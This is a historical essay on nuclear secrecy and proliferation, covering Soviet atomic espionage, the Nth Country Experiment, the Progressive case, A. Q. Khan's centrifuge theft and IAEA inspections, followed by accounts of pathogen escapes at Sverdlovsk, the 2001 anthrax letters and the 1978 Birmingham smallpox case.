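Soviet intelligence learned about atomic bomb research before the Manhattan Project existed. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee reported that a bomb was feasible. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) dates the first Soviet information to that September. The likely source was John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, although he denied it in 1993. Donald Maclean, another Soviet agent in Britain, sent word at about the same time. The head of the American uranium committee had filed his copy of the report without showing it to his scientists, so Soviet intelligence may have had a summary slightly before those scientists did.

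Ord gives most of the dates below. Implosion means squeezing plutonium inwards with explosives to set off the chain reaction.

| Date | Source | What reached the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | Probably John Cairncross | Summary of the MAUD report |
| March 1943 | Uncertain, possibly Klaus Fuchs | The plutonium route to a bomb |
| October or November 1944 | Theodore Hall, physicist at Los Alamos | The basic science of implosion |
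| September 1945 | David Greenglass, Army machinist at Los Alamos | Details of parts of the implosion bomb |
| October 1945 | Klaus Fuchs, by then at Los Alamos | Very detailed account of the implosion bomb |

The entry for 1943 matters a great deal because plutonium was the Soviet Union's quicker route to a bomb. Ord puts a question mark beside Fuchs, who was still in Britain then. Another possible source is a never-identified physicist who passed on 237 summaries of secret American papers that spring, some of them about plutonium.

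Sources also disagree about the later deliveries. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Fuchs began passing on what he had learned at Los Alamos in June 1945, a month before Trinity. Hall was 19 when he offered his help. The Nuclear Museum says he did so in New York in October 1944, while the Department of Energy says November. Smithsonian Magazine stresses that Hall's information came before Fuchs's, while the Department of Energy considers it less detailed and useful mainly as a supplement and a check. A second source was valuable in itself because Soviet officials had to consider whether the Americans were feeding them a false design.

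In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet programme, noted that the latest batch of documents from spies he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. A Soviet estimate after the war put the total at 10,000. Some of the material came from people whom neither side ever identified. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret project documents at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried away. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never learned who he was.

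### Why the most damaging spies went unnoticed

The security system did catch some spies. In 1943 investigators found that employees of the radiation laboratory in Berkeley were passing information to Communist Party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings. The Chicago laboratory dismissed several more suspects in 1944. One of them was a reserve officer whom the Army had called up and sent to northern Canada. He had packed secret papers in his luggage.

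Finding a spy did not always lead to a conviction. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, by Klehr and Haynes, describes the case of Clarence Hiskey, a project chemist. The FBI and Army intelligence identified him and watched the Soviet officer who controlled him, but he was never convicted. An arrest would have meant bringing charges, which would have drawn attention to the project.

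These cases gave the project's officials too much confidence. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the official history, which credits "prompt action" with preventing the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information". That judgment was based only on the attempts that had been detected, which did not include what Fuchs and Hall had done at Los Alamos.

Most of the spies were volunteers who acted out of political conviction. Ord writes that Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money, and some spies were disgusted even by attempts to compensate them for their time. An investigator looking for debts or unexplained income would have found nothing. Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall were at Los Alamos together, and none of them knew that the other two were spying.

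Their politics did not stand out either. Many physicists had belonged to the American Communist Party before the war, and the project could not do its work if it excluded them all. Stricter vetting might have excluded Fuchs, who had been a Communist activist in Germany before he fled the Nazis, but if applied consistently it might also have excluded Oppenheimer. Fuchs also arrived as a member of the British mission, and the British government vouched for him.

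The Soviet Union's status as an ally also helped its spies. Soviet officials were in the United States to arrange shipments under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid, and some used this work as cover. They called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and sent them through the same airfield as the official supplies. When the Soviet Union openly asked for a kilogram of purified uranium, the Americans sent some they had deliberately left impure. A scientist who thought his government was unfairly withholding help from an ally could tell himself that he was only correcting this by passing on secrets.

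The Army and the FBI divided responsibility for catching spies. Under an agreement revised in February 1942, Army intelligence covered the military and much of the munitions industry, while the FBI shared responsibility for investigating espionage elsewhere. An investigation of a scientist who met a Soviet diplomat could easily involve both agencies, which did not trust each other. After the war, Groves told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on disloyalty.

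Compartmentalization gave little protection against Fuchs, because he worked on the bomb's design in the theoretical division and needed to know most of what he passed on for his job. It worked better against someone like Greenglass, who knew the parts he helped to make but much less about the physics.

The government identified Fuchs only after American codebreakers decrypted Soviet wartime cables in an operation called Venona. He confessed in January 1950, more than four years after he had handed over the design. According to the Nuclear Museum, he then identified his courier, Harry Gold, from photographs an FBI agent showed him. Gold's confession led investigators to Greenglass, who implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Rosenberg and his wife Ethel died in the electric chair in 1953. Hall admitted nothing under questioning, and the government dropped the case because a trial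 would have exposed Venona. The public learned about him only in the mid-1990s.

The Department of Energy thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept out all Soviet spies, given how many Americans sympathised with communism. The department is judging its own predecessors, but the difficulty of vetting supports its conclusion. Better cooperation between the agencies might have caught some spies sooner, but it would not have shown them which of the many left-wing physicists had passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

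### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, virtually identical in design to the Trinity device, on 29 August 1949. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviets one to two years, and the Department of Energy puts it at 12 to 18 months or more. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, has suggested two to three years. Nobody can test these estimates, which are informed judgments about what capable physicists would have done without the stolen papers.

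Another historian, Michael Gordin, thinks the Soviets may have saved little time from espionage and gained mostly certainty. Their scientists could not trust papers that might contain errors or deliberate falsehoods, so they repeated much of the work to check it. But checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, and the spies had also told them which routes were worth pursuing. Before 1943, for example, Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor could not run without enriched uranium, which would have put plutonium out of reach.

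The Soviet shortage of uranium also complicates the estimate. Kurchatov believed that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward the start of his first plutonium reactor by about a year. While the programme was waiting for uranium, better knowledge of bomb design could not have speeded it up much. Britain's experience also suggests that knowing the design was not enough to build a bomb quickly. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos legitimately, and Fuchs returned to Britain to work on its bomb, but Britain did not test one until 1952.

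Knowing that a design worked was still valuable, because a government with that knowledge can spend heavily on factories before its own scientists have finished their research.

### Secrets that escaped without spies

Censorship gave away part of the secret. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American journals had almost stopped publishing work on fission, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him what this probably meant. Ord reports that other Soviet observers had drawn the same conclusion in 1940, when the names of well-known physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. Ord doubts that the Americans could have prevented this inference. They might have had the missing scientists publish harmless papers, but that would have taken time the scientists couldn't spare.

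Perhaps the most valuable secret was that a bomb could be built. Before 1945 no government knew whether a bomb would take a few years or several decades, or what it would cost. The MAUD committee had estimated that a plant for making bomb uranium would cost 20 million dollars, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much. A government that gave up halfway would lose everything it had spent, which was a good reason not to start. This uncertainty held other countries back only until someone showed that it could be done.

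The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 proved that an atomic bomb could work, which the Americans could not keep secret once they had used one. The Soviet Union had already expanded its programme in 1942, after learning that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb, and it did so again immediately after the bombing. Spies had told Stalin's government a good deal by then, but they could not provide the proof that the destruction of a city did.

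Six days later the US government published a history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the book as playing "a very delicate game" between openness and secrecy. Groves had commissioned it because thousands of scientists would soon go back to universities and start talking. By publishing some of the information, he could draw a clear line and prosecute anyone who went beyond it. The Smyth Report covers the separation of uranium and the production of plutonium but does not mention implosion.

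The Smyth Report would have helped most countries a great deal. Ord thinks it helped the Soviet Union less, mainly by confirming what spies had already reported. Gordin considers it more important, as a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers who joined the Soviet programme. Both views can be right, because Moscow could give a published book to all of them but would hardly have circulated its spies' papers so widely.

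One correction to the report did harm. The first edition contained a sentence about a problem in the American reactors, which Groves had considered a borderline secret, and officials removed it from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. If officials had left the sentence in, it would have been one technical remark among hundreds. The evidence for the comparison is the Russian translation, which follows the second edition but includes the deleted sentence word for word.

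### What secrecy cost

Secrecy raised the risk of a criticality accident at the Oak Ridge uranium plant, because staff did not know how much enriched uranium they could safely keep together. Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman*, a short biography on a blog, quotes Feynman's account of inspecting the plant for Los Alamos. Staff were wheeling around glass containers of uranium solution without knowing the danger. The physicist Emilio Segrè had already reported large stacks of boxes in one room. Feynman saw more on the other side of the wall, and the wall would have done little to keep the two stacks from acting as a single mass.

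Feynman had instructions not to tell the employees about the danger. On advice, he answered that Los Alamos "cannot be responsible for the safety of the Oak Ridge Plant" unless they were told, and he got permission to explain it to them. He was a gifted storyteller recalling events decades later, so the details may be embellished, and no criticality accident happened at Oak Ridge during the war. Even so, his story shows a weakness in compartmentalization. The rule allowed workers to know whatever their jobs required, which plainly included how to store uranium safely. But the people who applied the rule did not realise this, and the workers did not know there was a danger to ask about.

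Many scientists also complained that secrecy slowed the research. After the war, Szilard told a congressional committee that the project could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. In his view, compartmentalization had kept the relevant facts apart, so scientists failed to see that they could make enough uranium-235. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month. He compared the policy to doing an extremely difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back". Compton, Oppenheimer and Teller worried about poor contact between the laboratories. British scientists suspected the Americans of using compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from them.

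Szilard's figure of eighteen months is hard to accept as a measurement, because he had fought with the Army throughout the war and other things also delayed the project. Ord blames much of the early delay on a badly run, underfunded committee, which made slow progress until a visiting physicist from the British programme asked why nobody had answered the MAUD report. That delay partly supports Szilard's complaint, since the scientists who needed the report had not seen it, but it had little to do with the Army's rules because the Army was not yet in charge.

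Groves thought compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. This is plausible for a factory worker with a fixed routine but less so for a physicist trying to solve a new problem, and the arrangements at Los Alamos suggest that Groves accepted this there. In September 1945, James Franck, a German-born physicist who worked in Chicago, conceded that the Army had needed to be strict but said that the wasted talent and lost time had been a "stiff price" for the country.

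### How far secrecy succeeded

The Army's main aim was to keep the bomb from Germany and Japan, and it succeeded. Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but the authorities quickly caught most of its agents, and none penetrated the project. German physicists suspected that the Allies were working on a bomb but learned nothing more. Rumours also reached Japan, but no Japanese spy got inside the project. The National Counterintelligence Center lists surprise among the security system's original purposes, and the bombing of Hiroshima did come as a surprise.

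Germany was a fairly easy opponent, however, because it could not draw on a large body of sympathisers among American and British scientists, many of whom were refugees from Hitler. The Soviet Union could, and it put far more effort into spying. The guards, clearances and censors that kept out German agents did not prevent leaks. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after the breakthrough.

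The American lead over the Soviet Union lasted four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. Secrecy accounts for some of that time, because the Soviet Union would presumably have moved faster with full access to American work. But the difficulty of making fissile material caused more of the delay than the secrecy of the design. Soviet scientists had the essential design by the end of 1945 and still needed almost four more years, which they spent largely on obtaining uranium, building reactors and producing plutonium.

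The official history says staff protected information largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. This helps explain why so many people kept quiet about work that few of them understood. Fuchs and Hall also acted on conviction, but they believed the Soviet Union should have the bomb too.

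## Nuclear weapons after 1945: controlling knowledge and controlling material

Once the Soviet Union had the design of the plutonium bomb and anyone could buy the Smyth Report, many officials expected nuclear weapons to spread quickly. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of that decade only six countries had tested a nuclear explosive, and Israel had probably built bombs without announcing it. North Korea became the ninth nuclear power when it tested a bomb in 2006. Governments had tried to control both the knowledge of how to build a bomb and the uranium or plutonium it needs, and the two efforts had very different results.

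### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested its first bomb in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", the next country to build one. The Livermore weapons laboratory tested whether such a country could design a bomb without access to any secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified American records, describes how the laboratory did this.

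The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year for a regular job at the laboratory. Their task was to design a weapon that, even in small numbers, would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use the laboratory's computers and any unclassified publication, but no classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have told them they were on the right track. They needed security clearances because, under American law, any bomb design they produced was secret as soon as it existed.

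They chose a plutonium bomb partly because the harder problem appealed to them, although they thought they could have designed a uranium one much sooner. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, and the design underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, later told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

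Livermore concluded that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon from public sources. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory had selected strictly, and its three recruits ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb could work, and they had two decades of published physics that the wartime scientists had lacked.

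They also did not have to build anything. Frank argued that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because much of the skill in weapons work comes from practice and colleagues. In the report's cost estimate, plutonium production was the main expense, at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them, with a staff of several hundred.

### The Progressive case

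The Atomic Energy Act, which made the Livermore design secret, also applies to private citizens. It restricts "all data" on the design or manufacture of atomic weapons unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret before any official has seen it, even if someone worked it out without access to government files.

In 1979 the government tried to enforce this rule against *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly. Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, had spent six months working out how a hydrogen bomb works. He had read public sources and, with the Department of Energy's permission, visited weapons plants and interviewed employees. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy gave a false sense of security and kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. When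 the magazine asked the department to check his article for accuracy, the department asked a court to stop publication.

The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The government replied that some of it was not, and that public facts can become dangerous when combined. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) sided with the government. He accepted Hans Bethe's sworn statement that the article's main concepts were unknown outside the weapons programmes. Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid approaches that don't work, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb also requires "a large, sophisticated industrial capability".

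Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. A wrongful ban would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct it. Wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He granted the injunction, which as far as he knew was the first of its kind in American history. His reasoning has a weakness, because he never estimated how much the article would raise the chance of a nuclear war. Without such an estimate, a judge could ban almost any publication on a sufficiently terrible subject.

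The injunction lasted about six months, during which more of the secret came out. Scientists at Argonne complained that the government's court statements had confirmed that Morland was broadly right. Officials had mistakenly declassified a report containing details of hydrogen bomb design, and a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found it on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter to a senator describing what he had deduced from public sources. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September.

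The government then dropped the case as pointless. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, 1979) records that the appeal was dismissed on 1 October, and Morland's article came out in the November issue. No higher court ruled in this case on whether the government may treat a citizen's own ideas as born secret.

### Khan and the centrifuge

Morland's article could not have given a government any bomb material. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing that material as the most difficult step in building a weapon. The most damaging leak after the war was therefore of a method for enriching uranium, and it came from a civilian company.

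A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms collect near the wall. Each machine separates very little, so a plant passes the gas through large numbers of them. Such a plant uses far less electricity than the wartime ones at Oak Ridge and is much easier to hide. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a government contractor's finding that even a relatively undeveloped country could build a centrifuge plant in secret, and could do it faster with foreign help. The Archive also reports that the United States reached an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands in 1960 to keep the technology secret.

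Those three European countries later formed URENCO, a consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. In May 1972 one of its Dutch subcontractors, the engineering firm FDO, hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, reports that Khan visited URENCO's plant at Almelo within a week. He had no official clearance to enter but went there many times with his employer's consent.

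*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, gives the file's two conflicting accounts of Khan's clearance. In one, he could see only "restricted" documents and received secret ones through a misunderstanding. In the other, he was cleared for secret work, but a security officer failed to tell the joint body of the three governments, which had to approve any foreigner. The officer had to retire. Khan spent 16 days translating papers on an advanced German centrifuge. He also took documents home, where his wife helped him translate them, and people at the plant saw him carrying a writing pad.

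Khan may have become a spy only after he arrived. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his services. The translation job came later that year. A background check in 1972 could hardly have detected an intention he formed two years later, and nobody reviewed his position after the Indian test. *Part 1* points out that the vetting was not meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though officials assumed that anyone with clearance could safely see centrifuge designs.

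In December 1975 Khan left for Pakistan with copies of centrifuge blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. An official Dutch report, quoted by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), concluded that he had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge his employer held.

### Warnings that came to nothing

Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he was asking about technical matters outside his work. According to the British file, the first concerns date from 1975. Frits Veerman, a photographer and colleague of Khan's, reported his suspicions and later lost his job. In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority found it plausible that his dismissal was connected with his warnings, according to a minister's letter on the Dutch government's publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen.

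In October 1975, FDO moved Khan off centrifuge work after he asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade fair in Switzerland. This limited what else he could see, but he kept what he had already collected and continued to seek information from former colleagues after he returned to Pakistan.

A second warning concerned Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend from Khan's student days who became one of his main suppliers. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a report for a research institute and a Dutch campaign against the arms trade, includes an account from Slebos's former employer, who says he saw Slebos with a suitcase of centrifuge drawings. The employer told security staff at URENCO's Dutch partner, and remembers them replying, "Why don't you go with him to Pakistan and grab his suitcase?"

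Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave another reason for the inaction. In a 2005 radio interview reported in Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, he said American intelligence had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could follow him. According to Expatica, he added that the Americans had thought it enough to block Khan's access to URENCO. Lubbers was recalling events from thirty years earlier, and he had a reason to emphasise the American role because he shared responsibility for them. If he was right, the decision to gather more intelligence gave Khan time to build his plant.

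The Dutch also failed to tell their partners. According to Hansard (1979), the record of British parliamentary debates, the MP Tam Dalyell complained that people in responsible positions in the Netherlands had known of the breach for four years without informing Britain or West Germany. He argued that a warning would have helped British officials see why Pakistan was buying high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Pakistan had begun ordering them in Europe in August 1975, before Khan left FDO. Hansard (1980) records that the Dutch government sent its parliament a report on the affair in early 1980 and said it deeply regretted what had happened.

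By then Pakistan had enriched its first uranium, in April 1978. The United States and Britain had begun a secret diplomatic campaign against its purchases (National Security Archive, 2011). A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had not been properly summoned.

### From buyer to seller

Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s. Around then, Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services had been watching him as a buyer and apparently missed the change. The table follows Laufer, who stresses that many of the dates are uncertain.

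| Country | Period | What Khan's network supplied or offered |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | About 1989 to 1995 | More than 2,000 centrifuge parts and assemblies |
| Iraq | 1990 | A bomb design and help with enrichment, according to an unverified memo; Iraq apparently suspected a trap |
| North Korea | About 1997 to 2003 | Possibly old centrifuges and drawings |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | Complete centrifuges, parts for more, and plans for a bomb |

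Iran kept its enrichment programme largely secret until 2002. In October 2003 authorities intercepted a German ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Inspectors then saw equipment there that diplomats said was clearly based on URENCO's Dutch and German designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted on his own. Pakistan's president pardoned him and put him under house arrest. Nobody had broken up the trade in what he had stolen until 28 years after he left FDO.

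### Inspecting the material

Fissile material is easier to control than a design because making it takes either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a chemical plant, and inspectors can count and weigh the product. An inventory can reveal that material has been stolen, but not that a design has been copied.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

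Each government declares what material it has and where, and records every movement. Inspectors compare these records with their own measurements and take samples. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. A store that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and sends out 60 should hold 90. If the inspectors find 89.5, the missing half-kilogram may be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or a theft.

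In a small store, inspectors can usually find out whether plutonium is missing or was measured wrongly. A plant that processes five tonnes of plutonium a year is much harder to check, because a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to 50 kilograms, enough for several bombs. Inspectors there also have to watch how the plant operates.

Iraq exposed a more basic weakness in inspections, which in practice covered only places where the government had declared nuclear material. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the material it declared at its main nuclear centre. Their accounts could balance while Iraq secretly worked on enrichment elsewhere, partly with a method the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. Inspectors learned the extent of the secret programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional agreement that gives inspectors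 access to more places and more information, but only in countries that accept it.

Inspectors did find the problem in North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985 and allowed them in from 1992. Their samples suggested that the country had produced plutonium more often than it had declared, and it refused them access to two sites where they might have settled the question. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in 1994. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors can report a violation but cannot stop it, so the response depends on other governments.

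### Why so few countries built the bomb

The difficulty of making fissile material slowed Pakistan down, as it had the Soviet Union. Pakistan spent about a decade on enrichment even with stolen blueprints and European suppliers. Foreign trade made such material easier to produce. Zia Mian, a physicist who wrote the foreword to Slijper's report, points out that India made the plutonium for its first bomb in a research reactor supplied by Canada.

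The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp thinks that technology has long ceased to be the main obstacle to proliferation. For *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the history of the centrifuge. He examined 21 programmes and talked to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to an interview with him in MIT News, *3 Questions*. He concluded that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing caught up. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with few skilled people and little equipment.

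This is strong evidence that export controls cannot keep centrifuges from a competent country for ever. It is weaker evidence that controls achieve nothing, because delay gives other governments time to discover a programme and put pressure on its leaders. Libya was still receiving centrifuge parts when the ship was stopped, six years after its first deliveries from Khan.

Most countries that could have built a bomb did not, so technical difficulty cannot explain their restraint. Kemp mentions Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but went no further. He thinks most such governments valued their economic and security ties with countries like the United States more than a bomb. Under pressure from the United States, which protected them both, South Korea gave up plans to buy a French plutonium plant in the 1970s and Taiwan closed a suspect reactor in 1988. But Britain and France built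 bombs despite being American allies. An alliance can also discourage enforcement. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment plant, then stopped pressing the issue after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan because it needed Pakistan's help.

The effect of international norms is harder to measure. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only one to have later tested its first bomb. However, a government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up little by joining, so the treaty's wide membership may partly reflect choices countries had already made. Kemp thinks norms matter and that governments could strengthen them, as they did the norms against chemical weapons, but he expects this to take time and to require a serious look at America's own arsenal.

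Finally, a country may have money and equipment but lack an organisation that can use them. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. Khan reportedly earned more than 100 million dollars from Libya, yet Libya never had a working enrichment plant. Pakistan's prime minister, by contrast, had given Khan his own laboratory and full control of enrichment after Khan quarrelled with the country's atomic energy commission.

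Too few countries have tried to build a nuclear bomb for anyone to measure the effect of each cause separately. But the cases suggest that alliances and norms mostly affected whether a government tried, while the supply of material and the quality of its organisations affected how long it took. After the 1960s, secrecy about bomb design did less than these factors to prevent or delay a bomb. A complete set of plans would still have helped a government without experienced physicists, and Libya was willing to take one.

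## Escapes from biological weapons plants and pathogen laboratories

Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing it, but this doesn't work for bacteria, because a thief can grow more from a trace of a culture and leave the laboratory's stock looking the same. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or making such weapons, provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, as Medical Xpress (2016) recounts. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969. Western governments got one of their first signs of the Soviet work when anthrax from a military laboratory killed people in a large city.

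### Sverdlovsk, 1979

Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. Its bacteria form spores, tough dormant cells that can survive for decades in soil. People usually catch it through the skin. Infection from breathing in the spores is much rarer and far more often fatal, but patients do not pass it on.

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. In 1988 two Soviet physicians visited the United States and described 96 cases, most of them intestinal, as would be expected from eating infected meat. Some scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. Meselson could not bring a team to Sverdlovsk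 until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) report that they first had to work out who had fallen ill, because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. They started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, and checked it against gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

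The team then asked relatives and friends where each patient had spent the first week of April. Five men who neither lived nor worked in the affected part of the city had attended army reserve classes there, beginning on Monday 2 April. They could hardly have breathed in the spores before that day. The team knew where 66 patients lived and worked, and plotted these places on a map. Sixty of the patients fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, with Compound 19 at its northern end. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

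Records from the city's airport showed that the wind had blown along this line for most of 2 April and hardly ever again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. Cases caused by infected meat would not have lined up with the wind, so Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April. They estimated that the cloud held between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, at most about the weight of a paper clip.

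They could not say what had caused the release. In the usual account, repeated in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, staff removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and ran the machines for several hours without replacing it. This account comes largely from Ken Alibek, later a senior official of the Soviet programme, who was not at the plant. The death toll is also uncertain. Some witnesses put it at about 105.

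Secrecy made the accident worse. Doctors identified anthrax through their own tests on 11 April, nine days after the release, and the military took little or no part in the medical response. Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households, burned uninspected meat at roadblocks and vaccinated most of the eligible adults in the district. Some of this probably helped, but the workers were looking for people who had shared a meal instead of those who had been downwind.

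Inhaled spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks, and antibiotics taken during that time can prevent the disease. In the case list that Meselson and colleagues compiled, at least 23 of the 66 people who died did not feel ill until 13 April or later. If the army had told doctors on 2 April what had escaped and which way the wind was blowing, they would have had more than a week to treat those people, though nobody can say how many would have lived. An official cover story left people unable to protect themselves, as had happened after the Trinity test.

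Soviet and Russian officials defended the false explanation for ten years, as The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab* reported when the study appeared. Russian newspapers began to question it in 1990. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the region in 1979, said that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. Soviet officials had known of the outbreak from the start, but independent scientists did not reach the city until thirteen years later, and they published their proof two years after that.

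### The anthrax letters of 2001

Someone who works in a laboratory can also take a pathogen out of it. In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five of them. Genetic tests showed that the spores belonged to a strain used in American defence research, so investigators looked for the source in the country's own laboratories.

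The FBI first investigated Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist, whom the government later paid millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit. The FBI then concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had helped the FBI analyse the anthrax letters. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and named him as the only person responsible, although no court ever examined the evidence.

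Much of the case rested on genetics. A small share of the spores in the letters carried unusual mutations. The FBI gathered more than a thousand samples of the strain from laboratories and found the same combination of mutations in only a few, all apparently descended from one flask in Ivins's care. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this work in 2011. It agreed that the results were consistent with the flask being the source but said the science alone could not prove it, because the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. Even a certain match would not have identified the culprit, because other people had access to the flask. The FBI's case against Ivins relied on circumstantial evidence, such as unexplained late nights in the laboratory. The FBI may be right about him, but the proof is weaker than the Justice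 Department claimed.

If Ivins did post the letters, he had the access and skill he needed, and the rules at the time gave others little reason to check on him. In 2002 Congress tightened the rules on listed pathogens and introduced the security assessments that laboratory workers now undergo. It also spent far more on defence against biological attack, which meant more laboratories and more people with access. A congressional watchdog counted 415 American laboratories working at the second-highest level of biological precautions in 2004. By 2008 there were 1,362, a figure that also appears in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Each new worker was a possible insider threat, though background checks would have kept out some unsuitable people.

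### Smallpox, SARS and foot-and-mouth disease

Civil laboratories with no weapons programme to hide have also lost control of pathogens. Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill with smallpox on 11 August 1978, ten months after the world's last natural case, in Somalia. She did not work with the virus, but her rooms were one floor above a laboratory that did. Doctors took almost two weeks to recognise the disease.

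An official inquiry concluded that Parker had caught a strain from the laboratory below, probably through a service duct. Safety inspectors prosecuted the university, but the court found the duct theory unconvincing and acquitted the university. The virus almost certainly came from the building, but nobody established how it reached her. Health officials isolated her contacts and vaccinated hundreds of people. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. Parker died on 11 September, a few days after the head of the laboratory had killed himself. The World Health Organization (WHO) later persuaded other laboratories to destroy or hand over their smallpox, and only two now officially hold it, one in the United States and one in Russia.

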